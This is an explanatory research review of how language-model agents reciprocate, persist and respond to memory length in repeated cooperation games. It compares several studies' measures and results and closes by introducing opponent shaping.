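
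## Do language-model agents treat partners as partners have treated them?

A purchasing agent that pays a supplier late after a short delivery may be responding to the supplier, or it may be repeating its own behaviour because its records show that it paid this supplier late last time. The difference matters to the supplier because full deliveries should soon lead an agent that responds to its partner to pay promptly again, but will have little effect on an agent that mostly copies its own past conduct.

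In repeated games, most language models respond to what a partner did, but how strongly they respond varies greatly between models, and a few do the opposite of reciprocating. Some common measures also wrongly count repetition as reciprocity.

### Four probabilities

Suppose an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma and remembers one round. That round can have gone four ways, so four probabilities of cooperating make up its whole response rule, apart from its first move. The agent's own last move comes first in each pair:

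- p(CC), after both players cooperated
- p(CD), after the agent cooperated and the partner defected
- p(DC), after the agent defected and the partner cooperated
- p(DD), after both defected

To measure reciprocity, hold the agent's own last move fixed and change the partner's from defection to cooperation. If the agent cooperated last time, its probability of cooperating changes by p(CC) − p(CD). If it defected, the change is p(DC) − p(DD). Reciprocity is the average of the two:

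reciprocity = [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)] / 2.

Persistence holds the partner's last move fixed and changes the agent's own:

persistence = [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)] / 2.

Tit-for-tat has the probabilities 1, 0, 1, 0, in the order of the list, which gives a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. An agent that always repeats its own last move has the probabilities 1, 1, 0, 0, which gives a reciprocity of 0 and a persistence of 1. A stationary agent scores 0 on both.

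An agent can also score 0 on both and still respond to its partner. An agent using win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a high payoff and changes it after a low one, so it cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round (1, 0, 0, 1). A third number, usually called matching, measures this: [p(CC) + p(DD) − p(CD) − p(DC)] / 2. These three numbers and the average of the four probabilities completely describe an agent's rule.

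An agent with the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 has a reciprocity of (0.9 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and a persistence of (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.5. It is more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates, but its own last move affects its next move more than the partner's does.

Comparing only the rounds in which the players made different moves mixes reciprocity with persistence, because both players' moves differ between the two cases. Subtracting the formulas above shows that p(CD) − p(DC) always equals persistence minus reciprocity. This agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner has exploited it and 40% of the time after it has exploited its partner, so the difference is 0.2, which is its persistence of 0.5 minus its reciprocity of 0.3. Someone who took the 0.2 as a measure of reciprocity would wrongly conclude that the agent rewards betrayal and punishes kindness.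 Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that researchers often make this mistake.

Persistence also changes how much reciprocity matters over a long relationship. If the partner always cooperates, the agent's long-run rate of cooperation q satisfies q = 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q), so q = 0.8. If the partner always defects, q = 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q), so q = 0.2. The gap of 0.6 is twice the agent's reciprocity of 0.3, because each response to the partner becomes a past move that the agent tends to repeat. When matching is zero, as it is here, the gap is reciprocity / (1 − persistence). Two raters, one who always cooperates and one who always defects, could therefore accurately report good conduct in 80% and 20% of their dealings with the same agent, although its reciprocity is only moderate.

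### Two copies of the same model

Han and colleagues estimated these quantities for five commercial models. Each model played 2,000 ten-round games against a copy of itself. They varied the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs, and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
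| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

All five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though for Claude Haiku 4.5 the difference was small. Qwen3 235B was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an older Google model that appears only in the paper's appendix, had a reciprocity of −0.17.

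The persistence figures probably overstate how much an agent's past moves affect its later ones, because they combine players with different instructions. Suppose that all players ignore history, and that half cooperate with probability 0.9 in every round and the other half with probability 0.1. A player who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first group, so the chance that it cooperates again is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82. After a defection the chance is 0.18. The pooled data would show a persistence of 0.64 (0.82 − 0.18), even though no player's past moves affect its later ones.

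Something similar could well have happened with Qwen3 235B. Oddly, it cooperated more when the prompt called it selfish than when the prompt called it cooperative, by 91 percentage points at the two smallest payoff sizes and by 68 points at the others. Its own last move was therefore a strong clue to which instruction it had received. The reciprocity figures should be less affected, because Han and colleagues paired the instructions in all combinations, so one player's move gave no information about the other's instruction. They present both measures as descriptions and do not claim to have found a cause.

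A more basic limitation of self-play is that if two copies cooperate from the start, every round is CC, and the other three probabilities remain unknown. In Han and colleagues' experiment, chance and the conflicting instructions made the copies choose different moves fairly often. Even so, 38 of the 250 combinations of model, language and payoff size had too few rounds of at least one kind to estimate the corresponding probability.

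A ten-round game also contains only nine moves that follow an earlier round, spread over four situations. Estimating a probability near one half to within ten percentage points takes about 96 observations, so estimating one for each situation would take about 43 games, even if the situations were equally common. Han and colleagues had about 36,000 such moves for each model, which is ample for an average across many games but doesn't reveal the rule behind any single game. They acknowledge that ten rounds cannot establish that a model is playing tit-for-tat. An average over one-round histories also cannot show whether the agent was reacting to something that happened three rounds earlier.

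### Opponents with known rules

An experimenter who controls the partner can create disagreement instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and classed ten of them as cooperation games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models played against 13 programmed opponents. These included tit-for-tat, players that always cooperated or always defected, a random player, and grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner first defects and then always defects. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, also played each other and themselves.

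Affonso summarises each model by how often it cooperates after its opponent has cooperated (the reciprocation rate) and after its opponent has defected (the forgiveness rate). He then sorts the models into types. The main text describes four types, but the supplement defines six and uses all of them in its table. The main text omits moderate and weak reciprocators, which together account for eight of the 25 models. The table below gives the rates, as percentages, for an example of each type and for GPT-4.1.

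| Model | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Type in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 | Weak reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | Anti-reciprocator |

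In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 20 times as likely to cooperate after cooperation as after defection, while GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated with anyone. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often with opponents who had just defected than with those who had just cooperated, so a partner could gain by treating it badly.

The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less reliable. Grudge-holders are supposed to have a forgiveness rate below 3%, but the supplement lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator even though its rate is also below 3%. The rates for the most capable models come from few observations, because each model played each opponent only once per game. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave about 8 of 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, forgave about 5 of 181.

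A low forgiveness rate isn't evidence that an agent holds a grudge. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a forgiveness rate of zero, because neither cooperates straight after a defection. But tit-for-tat cooperates again as soon as its partner does, while grim trigger never cooperates again. To tell them apart, one has to look at what the agent does after a partner has defected and then started to cooperate again. Affonso's two rates don't separate those rounds from rounds in which the partner had always cooperated.

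The rates also leave out the agent's own last move, so an agent that tends to repeat its own moves can appear to reciprocate. Suppose an agent ignores its partner and repeats its own last move 90% of the time. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the partner's last move copies the agent's move from two rounds ago. The agent's current move matches that earlier move if the agent has since repeated itself twice or switched twice, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The agent therefore has a reciprocation rate of 82% and a forgiveness rate of 18%, and would count as a moderate reciprocator by Affonso's thresholds.

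Persistence can't fully explain the behaviour of the models that reciprocated most. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every opening round but in only 71% of second rounds, when it had seen one move from its opponent and had no defection of its own to repeat. Affonso also reports that the leading Claude models always cooperated with opponents who always cooperated, and cooperated far less with those who always defected. An agent that only repeated its own earlier moves would have kept cooperating with both.

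How an agent responds to its partner may also depend on how many rounds are left. The prompts specified a ten-round game, and a partner cannot retaliate for a defection in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but in none of the tenth, a change its partners could not have predicted from its record in the first nine. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds, compared with the 10 to 20% that Affonso cites for people.

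A response rule also does not carry over reliably from one version of a product to the next. The reciprocation rate rose from 12.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 83.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 67.2% for GPT-4o Mini to 2.1% for GPT-5 Nano. An agent whose model is replaced may therefore keep all its notes but respond to them quite differently.

### Generous and extortionate partners

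*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used subtler partners than ones that always cooperate or always defect. These partners cooperate with probabilities that depend on the previous round. The extortionate ones cooperate often enough for cooperation to benefit the agent, but keep most of the gains for themselves. The generous ones help to sustain mutual cooperation. Each type had a mild and a strong version, and every model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the four partners.

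The researchers report two measures. The first is the difference between a model's rates of cooperation with generous and with extortionate partners. The second is p(CC) − p(CD), the drop in the model's cooperation when its partner defects rather than cooperates. The model's own last move is cooperation in both cases, so a tendency to repeat that move can't distort the second measure. The researchers don't report the other half of reciprocity, p(DC) − p(DD), which would show whether a partner's cooperation can get an agent that has started defecting to cooperate again.

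The five open models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On average, these three cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous partners, but the difference ranged from 2 points for Olmo-3-7B-Think to 53 points for Qwen3-8B. Their cooperation fell by an average of 49 points after a betrayal. The other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, hardly distinguished between the partners. After a betrayal, Gemma cooperated 14 points less and Llama 28 points more.

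Against extortionate partners, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection, where both sides earn little. Jung and colleagues call this a failure of coordination and attribute it to short-sighted calculation, because the models often calculated the payoff of a single round in their written reasoning. That seems right for some of the defection, but an agent that refuses to be extorted will also end up near mutual defection, and low payoffs alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

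When Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt reminding Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not give the highest total over the game, the gap between its responses to generous and extortionate partners rose from 53 to 80 points. That change is about as large as the difference between some models. The summary table in *SODE* makes the gain look larger than it was, because it compares the 80 points with the 29-point average for all three reasoning models instead of Qwen3-8B's own 53.

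### Sharing a cost with partners who give too much or too little

Cooperating with partners who cooperate is an obvious way to play the prisoner's dilemma, but in other games a sensible agent may contribute less when its partners contribute more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses one such game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. Splitting the target equally requires 2 units per player per round.

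When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models tested contributed close to an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit. These games cannot show whether a model always pays 2 or pays 2 because the others do.

Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted partners. Some groups of partners always gave nothing, some always gave 4, and some gave or copied the equal share. In the groups that gave fixed amounts, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while the level of risk explained very little. Most of the models did adapt to their partners, despite the paper's title.

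The models didn't all adapt in the same direction. With partners who gave nothing or who gave 4, the agent could no longer affect the outcome after about six rounds. Up to that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an average of 14.2 units with generous partners and 7.7 with stingy ones. The other four models gave less with generous partners than with stingy ones. Qwen3-235B, for instance, averaged 12.3 units with generous partners and 17.8 with stingy ones, while GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.5 and 8.5. They may have given less because further contributions are wasted when partners are already filling the pool, rather than out of ingratitude. Luna's low contributions were close to the best available play.

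Contributions made after the outcome was settled are harder to justify. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing once it was settled. Qwen3-235B put in another 12.1 units when the target was already out of reach, and Grok 4.20 put in another 16.2 when the pool was already full. Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed past contributions but not their total. But the models may also have consistent tendencies across games, since Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 had the highest persistence in the prisoner's dilemma, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that gave clearly more to generous partners, had the highest reciprocity.

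Neither measure captures how Qwen3-235B behaved in the last round. With partners who paid the equal share, it paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the group missed the target by that one payment in almost every game. In mixed groups that entered the last round needing exactly one more equal share from each member, it paid nothing in 92% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This behaviour depended on the round number, since the partners had done nothing to provoke it and Qwen3-235B had not acted this way before.

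### Fixed and shuffled partners

In all of these experiments, the agent faced the same partners from the first round to the last. Its memory of how those partners behaved was also its memory of how partners behave in general, so the results can't show whether it would treat one partner worse because of how another had behaved. Shuffling the partners between rounds can show this.

In separate long series, the agent with the probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 cooperates 80% of the time with a supplier that always cooperates and 20% of the time with one that always defects. If it instead meets one of the two at random each round, the rates stay the same as long as it keeps a separate record for each supplier and applies its rule to the right one. If it reacts only to the last round, whichever supplier was in it, it cooperates half the time with both, so one supplier's defections reduce its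 cooperation with the other. An agent with high persistence and no reciprocity would treat the two suppliers alike, whether it met them in separate series or at random.

A drop in total cooperation after shuffling could mean that the agent has lost track of who did what, or that it sees less reason to cooperate with a partner it might not meet again. Comparing how the agent treats each partner helps distinguish these explanations, provided that the number of rounds and the length of the record stay the same.

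Jung and colleagues came close to this design with groups of five players, all running on the same model. Over many episodes, every player played each of the others for ten rounds at a time and saw only anonymous totals from earlier episodes. In some groups, two players had instructions to always cooperate. The other three then cooperated more often if they ran on reasoning models, and somewhat less often if they ran on other models. But each of the three played directly against both unconditional cooperators, so the increase may have come from ordinary reciprocity within those matches rather than greater trust in everyone. Partners were anonymous in every group, so the study also had no comparison with players who could recognise each other.

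Their test with strangers is cleaner because it lasted one round, so the agent had no earlier move to repeat. The agent saw a score and a short record of how the stranger had treated others. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other two models 37 points more. Those two had barely distinguished generous from extortionate partners over 30 rounds of playing with them directly. They could evidently act on a partner's past conduct when the prompt summarized it as a number, though they made little use of the same kind of information in a list of moves.

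## Does a longer memory of a partner make an agent more cooperative?

In experiments, language models cooperated more when they could see two past rounds than when they saw none, but many cooperated much less when they could see dozens. The purchasing agent might therefore cooperate less with a supplier if it reads their last eighty orders before deciding when to pay than if it reads only the last two, even though the longer record should make it easier to tell whether the supplier is honest.

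### What theory predicts

*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that players who remember nothing can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability. A partner has no selfish reason to treat such an agent well, because nothing the partner does will affect the agent's next move.

Players who remember past rounds can punish a partner for defecting, which is why cooperation can be the better choice in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when another round is likely enough. Remembering one round is sufficient. Suppose both players cooperate if both cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defect. After the first defection, both defect in every later round, even once neither remembers the first defection.

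In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result, a folk theorem. An equilibrium of the one-round game is a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only their own. If another outcome is better for everyone than such an equilibrium, repeated play can sustain it, provided the game is likely enough to continue. A version of the theorem holds for players who see only a limited number of past rounds, as long as that number is large enough. But constant defection remains an equilibrium. The theorem shows that history makes cooperation possible, not that players will cooperate or that extra history will help them.

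Extra history could also harm cooperation. If a partner defects by accident once in 100 rounds, a record of its last two moves contains an accident about 2% of the time, and a record of its last 80 moves does so 55% of the time. An agent that reacts to any defection in its record will therefore react much more often with the longer record. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) lists mathematical models in which longer memory supports cooperation, others in which it traps players in cycles of punishment, and others in which the effect depends on the game. In all of these models, the modeller decides in advance how players use their memory, so only experiments can show how a language model uses its history.

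### Seven models with up to 80 rounds of history

Liu and colleagues ran the largest such experiment, with seven open models from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. Before each move, the prompt listed every player's moves and payoffs from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. It also included the 99% chance of another round and an instruction to maximise long-run total payoff. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a move. Each setting had three runs.

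Three of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, each of two players claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, but the lower claimant gains an extra 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Claiming 4 against a partner's 5 earns 6, so each player is tempted to undercut the other.

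Giving agents a history of two rounds instead of none raised cooperation in all 28 combinations of model and game. Liu and colleagues found that as the history grew beyond two rounds, cooperation fell in 18 combinations, a decline they call the memory curse, and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in six of the 28 combinations, by history length.

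| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
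| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The cursed and immune groups are not sharply separated. Mistral-7B counts as cursed in the trust game, although its cooperation fell by only three points between lengths 2 and 80. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B counts as immune in the same game, although its cooperation dropped to 90.2% at length 10. The overall pattern doesn't depend on such cases, because cooperation fell by more than 20 points between lengths 2 and 80 in 15 of the 18 cursed combinations.

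Rewards do not always fall as sharply as cooperation. In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5 as cooperation. By that measure, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% at length 2 to 8.0% at length 80, but its average reward fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, about what two players earn when both claim 4. The loss was larger in the trust game, where Gemma-3-12B's average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Constant cooperation would have earned 10 and constant defection 4.

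The effect of a longer history depended as much on the game as on the model. Five of the seven models kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma however long the history was, but only one did in the trust game. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma once it had any history, so a researcher who tested it only on that game would have concluded that a long memory did not make it less cooperative.

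Gemma-3-12B's written reasoning in the trust game suggests why cooperation failed to recover. When the model could see two past rounds, it proposed a cooperative move to break a run of defections. When it could see 80, it wrote in round 256 that its partner consistently defected and that it would keep defecting too. The partner was a copy of the same model with the same record, so each player's defections gave the other a reason to keep defecting.

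Long histories also made the results less predictable. In the public goods game, Llama-4-Scout averaged 45.8% cooperation with a history length of 80, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs, compared with 0.2 points at a length of 2. Liu and colleagues attribute this to chance events early in a game, which remain in the agent's history when the record is long. Each setting had only three runs, so averages with this much variation are rough estimates.

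### Whose memory does the damage

In these games, a longer history changed what each agent saw and also how its partner behaved, since the partner had the longer history too. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues paired a player who saw 2 rounds with one who saw 80. These are the percentages for Gemma-3-12B in the trust game:

| | Partner sees 2 rounds | Partner sees 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees 2 rounds | 51.2 | 38.0 |
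| Agent sees 80 rounds | 17.7 | 9.5 |

Lengthening the agent's own history lowered its cooperation by 33.5 points with a short-memory partner and by 28.5 with a long-memory one, an average of 31. Lengthening the partner's history lowered it by about 11 on average. The agent's own memory therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total fall of 41.7 points. Its share was between 70% and 85% for GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.3-70B. Cooperation fell little in Mistral-7B, the fifth model in this test.

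This is good evidence that a long memory affects the agent that has it directly, and not only through a partner who has become less cooperative. But the partner's behaviour still isn't held constant. A short-memory partner responds to the agent's defections with some of its own, and the agent sees those for the next 80 rounds, so some of those 31 points come from the partner's responses. A scripted partner that made the same moves whatever the agent did would remove this feedback, but Liu and colleagues report no such test. The record also lists the agent's own moves, so the agent may partly be repeating itself rather than responding to its partner.

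The results for groups of three were less consistent. When one GPT-OSS-20B player with a short memory joined two with long memories in the public goods game, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they contributed 5.0% of the time. For Llama-4-Scout, the difference was less than one percentage point. Mixed groups of that model contributed about 90% of the time, more than groups with only short memories (82.6%) or only long ones (45.8%). The Llama-4-Scout results don't fit Liu and colleagues' description of distrust spreading from long-memory players to the rest of a group.

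### Changing the record without changing its length

Models often handle long inputs badly, so the amount of text alone might explain the fall. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by keeping the history at 80 rounds but replacing all except the most recent ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
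| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

All five models cooperated more with the false record than with the real one, so length alone can't be the cause. They also cooperated more with the false record than when they saw just two real rounds, so the invented rounds did more than hide old defections. A long record of cooperation made the models more cooperative than a short record did, which suggests that a long memory strengthens whatever pattern it contains.

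The benefit shrank as Liu and colleagues put real rounds back into the record. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 46.0% of the time with 10 real rounds and 10.6% with 40, almost back to its original rate. At 40, the older half of the record still showed perfect cooperation, but the recent half did not.

A second version of the test, in the traveler's dilemma, compared an invented history of pure cooperation with one that mixed full cooperation and full defection. Both kept two real rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time with the first history and 3.1% with the second. Mistral-7B dropped from 52.4% to 28.8%, while Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated almost every time with either. Defections in a history can therefore reduce cooperation even when the history's length stays the same, though not in every model.

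### Does written reasoning make it worse?

When Liu and colleagues also had the models state their move without any reasoning, the problem disappeared in some settings. At length 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of trust-game rounds without reasoning and in 6.9% with it. In the traveler's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate was 100% without reasoning and 35.3% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the memory curse, perhaps because listing past defections makes it easier to justify another. Jung and colleagues likewise warn that reasoning models may pursue short-term gains and abandon cooperation, but they compared different models, not one model with and without its reasoning.

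But these comparisons cover only the game in which reasoning hurt each model most, and the full results are more mixed. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public goods game at history lengths 2, 5 and 80, but it contributed 79.2% of the time at length 3, a jump that trust would not explain. With reasoning, it contributed 53.0% of the time at length 80. For most history lengths without reasoning, it chose the same move in every round, cooperating in two games and defecting in the other two. An agent that always makes the same move is insensitive to history, but that doesn't show it has learned to forgive.

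Written reasoning can make the decline worse, but some models declined even without it. With the reasoning removed, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 90.6% at length 2 to 1.6% at length 80 in the trust game, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 96.8% to 25.3% in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Training a model to look ahead

In the models' reasoning, Liu and colleagues counted words and phrases about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", and others about risk and past patterns, such as "betray" and "consistently". At length 80, words and phrases about the future made up 50% of the total in the settings where cooperation lasted and 34% in those where it declined. The lower share could be a result of the decline rather than its cause, since a player in a long run of mutual defection has less cooperation to write about.

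To test whether forward-looking reasoning affects cooperation, researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of such reasoning selected from the public goods game. Training changed only a small set of added weights. At a memory length of 80, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in three games that weren't part of the training: from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. At some intermediate lengths, however, between 12% and 25% of the traveler's dilemma runs still ended in a race to defect.

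Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final move, but 98% of those that passed their filter led to cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Games between two trained copies can't distinguish these possibilities, because an agent that always cooperates and one that cooperates for good strategic reasons both score 100% against a cooperative partner. The two agents would behave differently against a partner who kept defecting, so a trust model would need to distinguish between them.

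### Agents that can walk away

Hishiki and colleagues studied memory in 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents moved around a square 500 units wide and played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone within 50 units. At each of 500 steps, an agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move. Gains and losses were larger with closer partners. The prompt listed the agent's latest encounters with each neighbour, up to a limit of 0, 1, 2 or 3.

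In one condition, each agent also received random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. In the other, the prompt didn't mention personality. The table shows the percentage of agents that cooperated.

| Past encounters shown | With personalities | Without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 83.4 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 50.9 |

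When the agents had personalities, remembering a single encounter was enough to end most cooperation, and at memory length 3 the agents scattered until they had 2.5 neighbours on average instead of 17.6. Cooperation declined much more slowly without personalities. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with disagreeable or anxious profiles defected first and that distrust then spread through memory. Agreeable agents did cooperate more, with a correlation of 0.55 at memory length 1. But the agents with personalities both varied and had prompts that mentioned personality, so either difference could explain the faster decline. Giving every agent the same average personality scores would show which mattered.

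The result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models cooperated more with a short history than with none. The results probably differ because "no memory" meant different things in the two studies. Hishiki and colleagues' agents could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so even with a memory length of 0 they could respond to its latest move. The program also reversed 3% of all choices at random, so longer records regularly included defections that no agent had chosen.

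### How people compare

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, found that cooperation between people similarly rose and then fell as memory grew longer, but over a much shorter range of memory lengths. They had 368 students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Because students couldn't be made to forget earlier rounds, the researchers kept players anonymous and changed the pairs at random after every round. In place of the students' own memory of a partner, the screen showed the moves from the last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times the two had met.

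Cooperation started near 50% in every group. It dropped to about 10% among students who saw no history and recovered to more than 50% among the rest. It was highest, at about 60%, among those who saw two past encounters. That was significantly higher than among those who saw none or four, but Ma and colleagues report no such difference from one or three, so the best history length could be slightly shorter or longer than two.

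They explain the peak by two opposing effects. A long record of unbroken cooperation makes people less likely to risk it for a quick gain, while remembered defections weigh more heavily than remembered cooperation. For the students whose choices depended mainly on their partner's record, they write the probability of cooperating as

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where L is the number of encounters shown and n is how many times the partner cooperated in them. They estimate α at about 0.097 and σ at about 0.30. If a partner has always cooperated, the formula gives 70% for one encounter, 91% for two and 99% for four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it gives 80% for two encounters and 76% for four. More history thus helps a reliable partner and hurts an unreliable one, much as the invented records did with language models.

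Ma and colleagues chose the values of α and σ to match the cooperation rates in their experiment, so the good fit is weak support for the explanation. After mutual defection, students who saw only one past encounter were more likely to try cooperating again than those who saw two or more, which supports the explanation more directly. The experiment can't show how people would respond to a list of 80 past rounds. In real life, people also forget much of what happened, while a model's transcript stays complete until somebody shortens it.

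### Newer models

By 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash was dated, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested were either small or dated. Tewolde and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, using six that included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a single round with no history, all but the older GPT-4o almost always defected. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models' average rose from 7% to 59% when they played repeatedly and could see the last three rounds. Repeated play added the prospect of future rounds as well as a history, so the gain can't be attributed to memory alone.

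Tewolde and colleagues also varied the history length in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it made little difference to repeated play with the same partner. But they compared only lengths 2, 3 and 4, and in their main experiments another round followed with probability 0.8, so games averaged five rounds. Most of the declines that Liu and colleagues found came at longer histories, and they were rarest in the prisoner's dilemma. No one appears to have published a test of the frontier models of 2026 with dozens of rounds of history, so it is unknown whether they share the problem.

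### What this means for a trust score

Suppose a rater plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-OSS-20B at history length 2 and sees it cooperate in 92 of them. The beta score is 93/102, or 0.91. At length 80, the model cooperated about 21% of the time against a copy of itself, which would give a score of 22/102, or 0.22. The weights, the game and the instructions are the same in both cases. A developer who extends an agent's memory to make it more useful could therefore invalidate its existing score without anyone noticing.

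The effective history length can also change without an update. An agent that can see 80 rounds has seen only two after the second round, so a new partner starts with an agent that has a short history. Liu and colleagues' reward figures suggest that this matters. They report a plain average over each game and a weighted average that favours earlier rounds, with the first 100 rounds of a 500-round game counting for nearly two-thirds of the total. For GPT-OSS-120B in the trust game at length 80, the weighted average was 6.00 and the plain average was 4.75, which means that the players did better early on. At length 2, the two averages were almost equal, at 9.88 and 9.78.

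A supplier's rating of the purchasing agent after its first ten orders may therefore be accurate for those orders but too favourable as a prediction of the hundredth. More ratings from other new suppliers would make the score look more certain but repeat the error. Checking whether the score will hold requires observing the agent with a long record in its memory, and preferably with more than one kind of record, since the same model can make opposite choices after 80 rounds of cooperation and after 80 rounds of quarrelling.

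## Can a partner deliberately shape an agent through interaction?

A partner who knows that an agent's choices depend on its record of past interactions can choose moves to shape that record. In the experiments so far, the partners were copies of the agent, scripted players or strangers, and they did not plan their moves around what the agent would learn. Research on multi-agent learning includes partners that do plan this way, a practice called opponent shaping even when both sides stand to gain.

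Partners can shape agents, sometimes to an extreme degree. But the most extreme results come from agents whose weights change between games, and fewer experiments test agents that change only through what they read.

### Choosing moves for what the partner will learn

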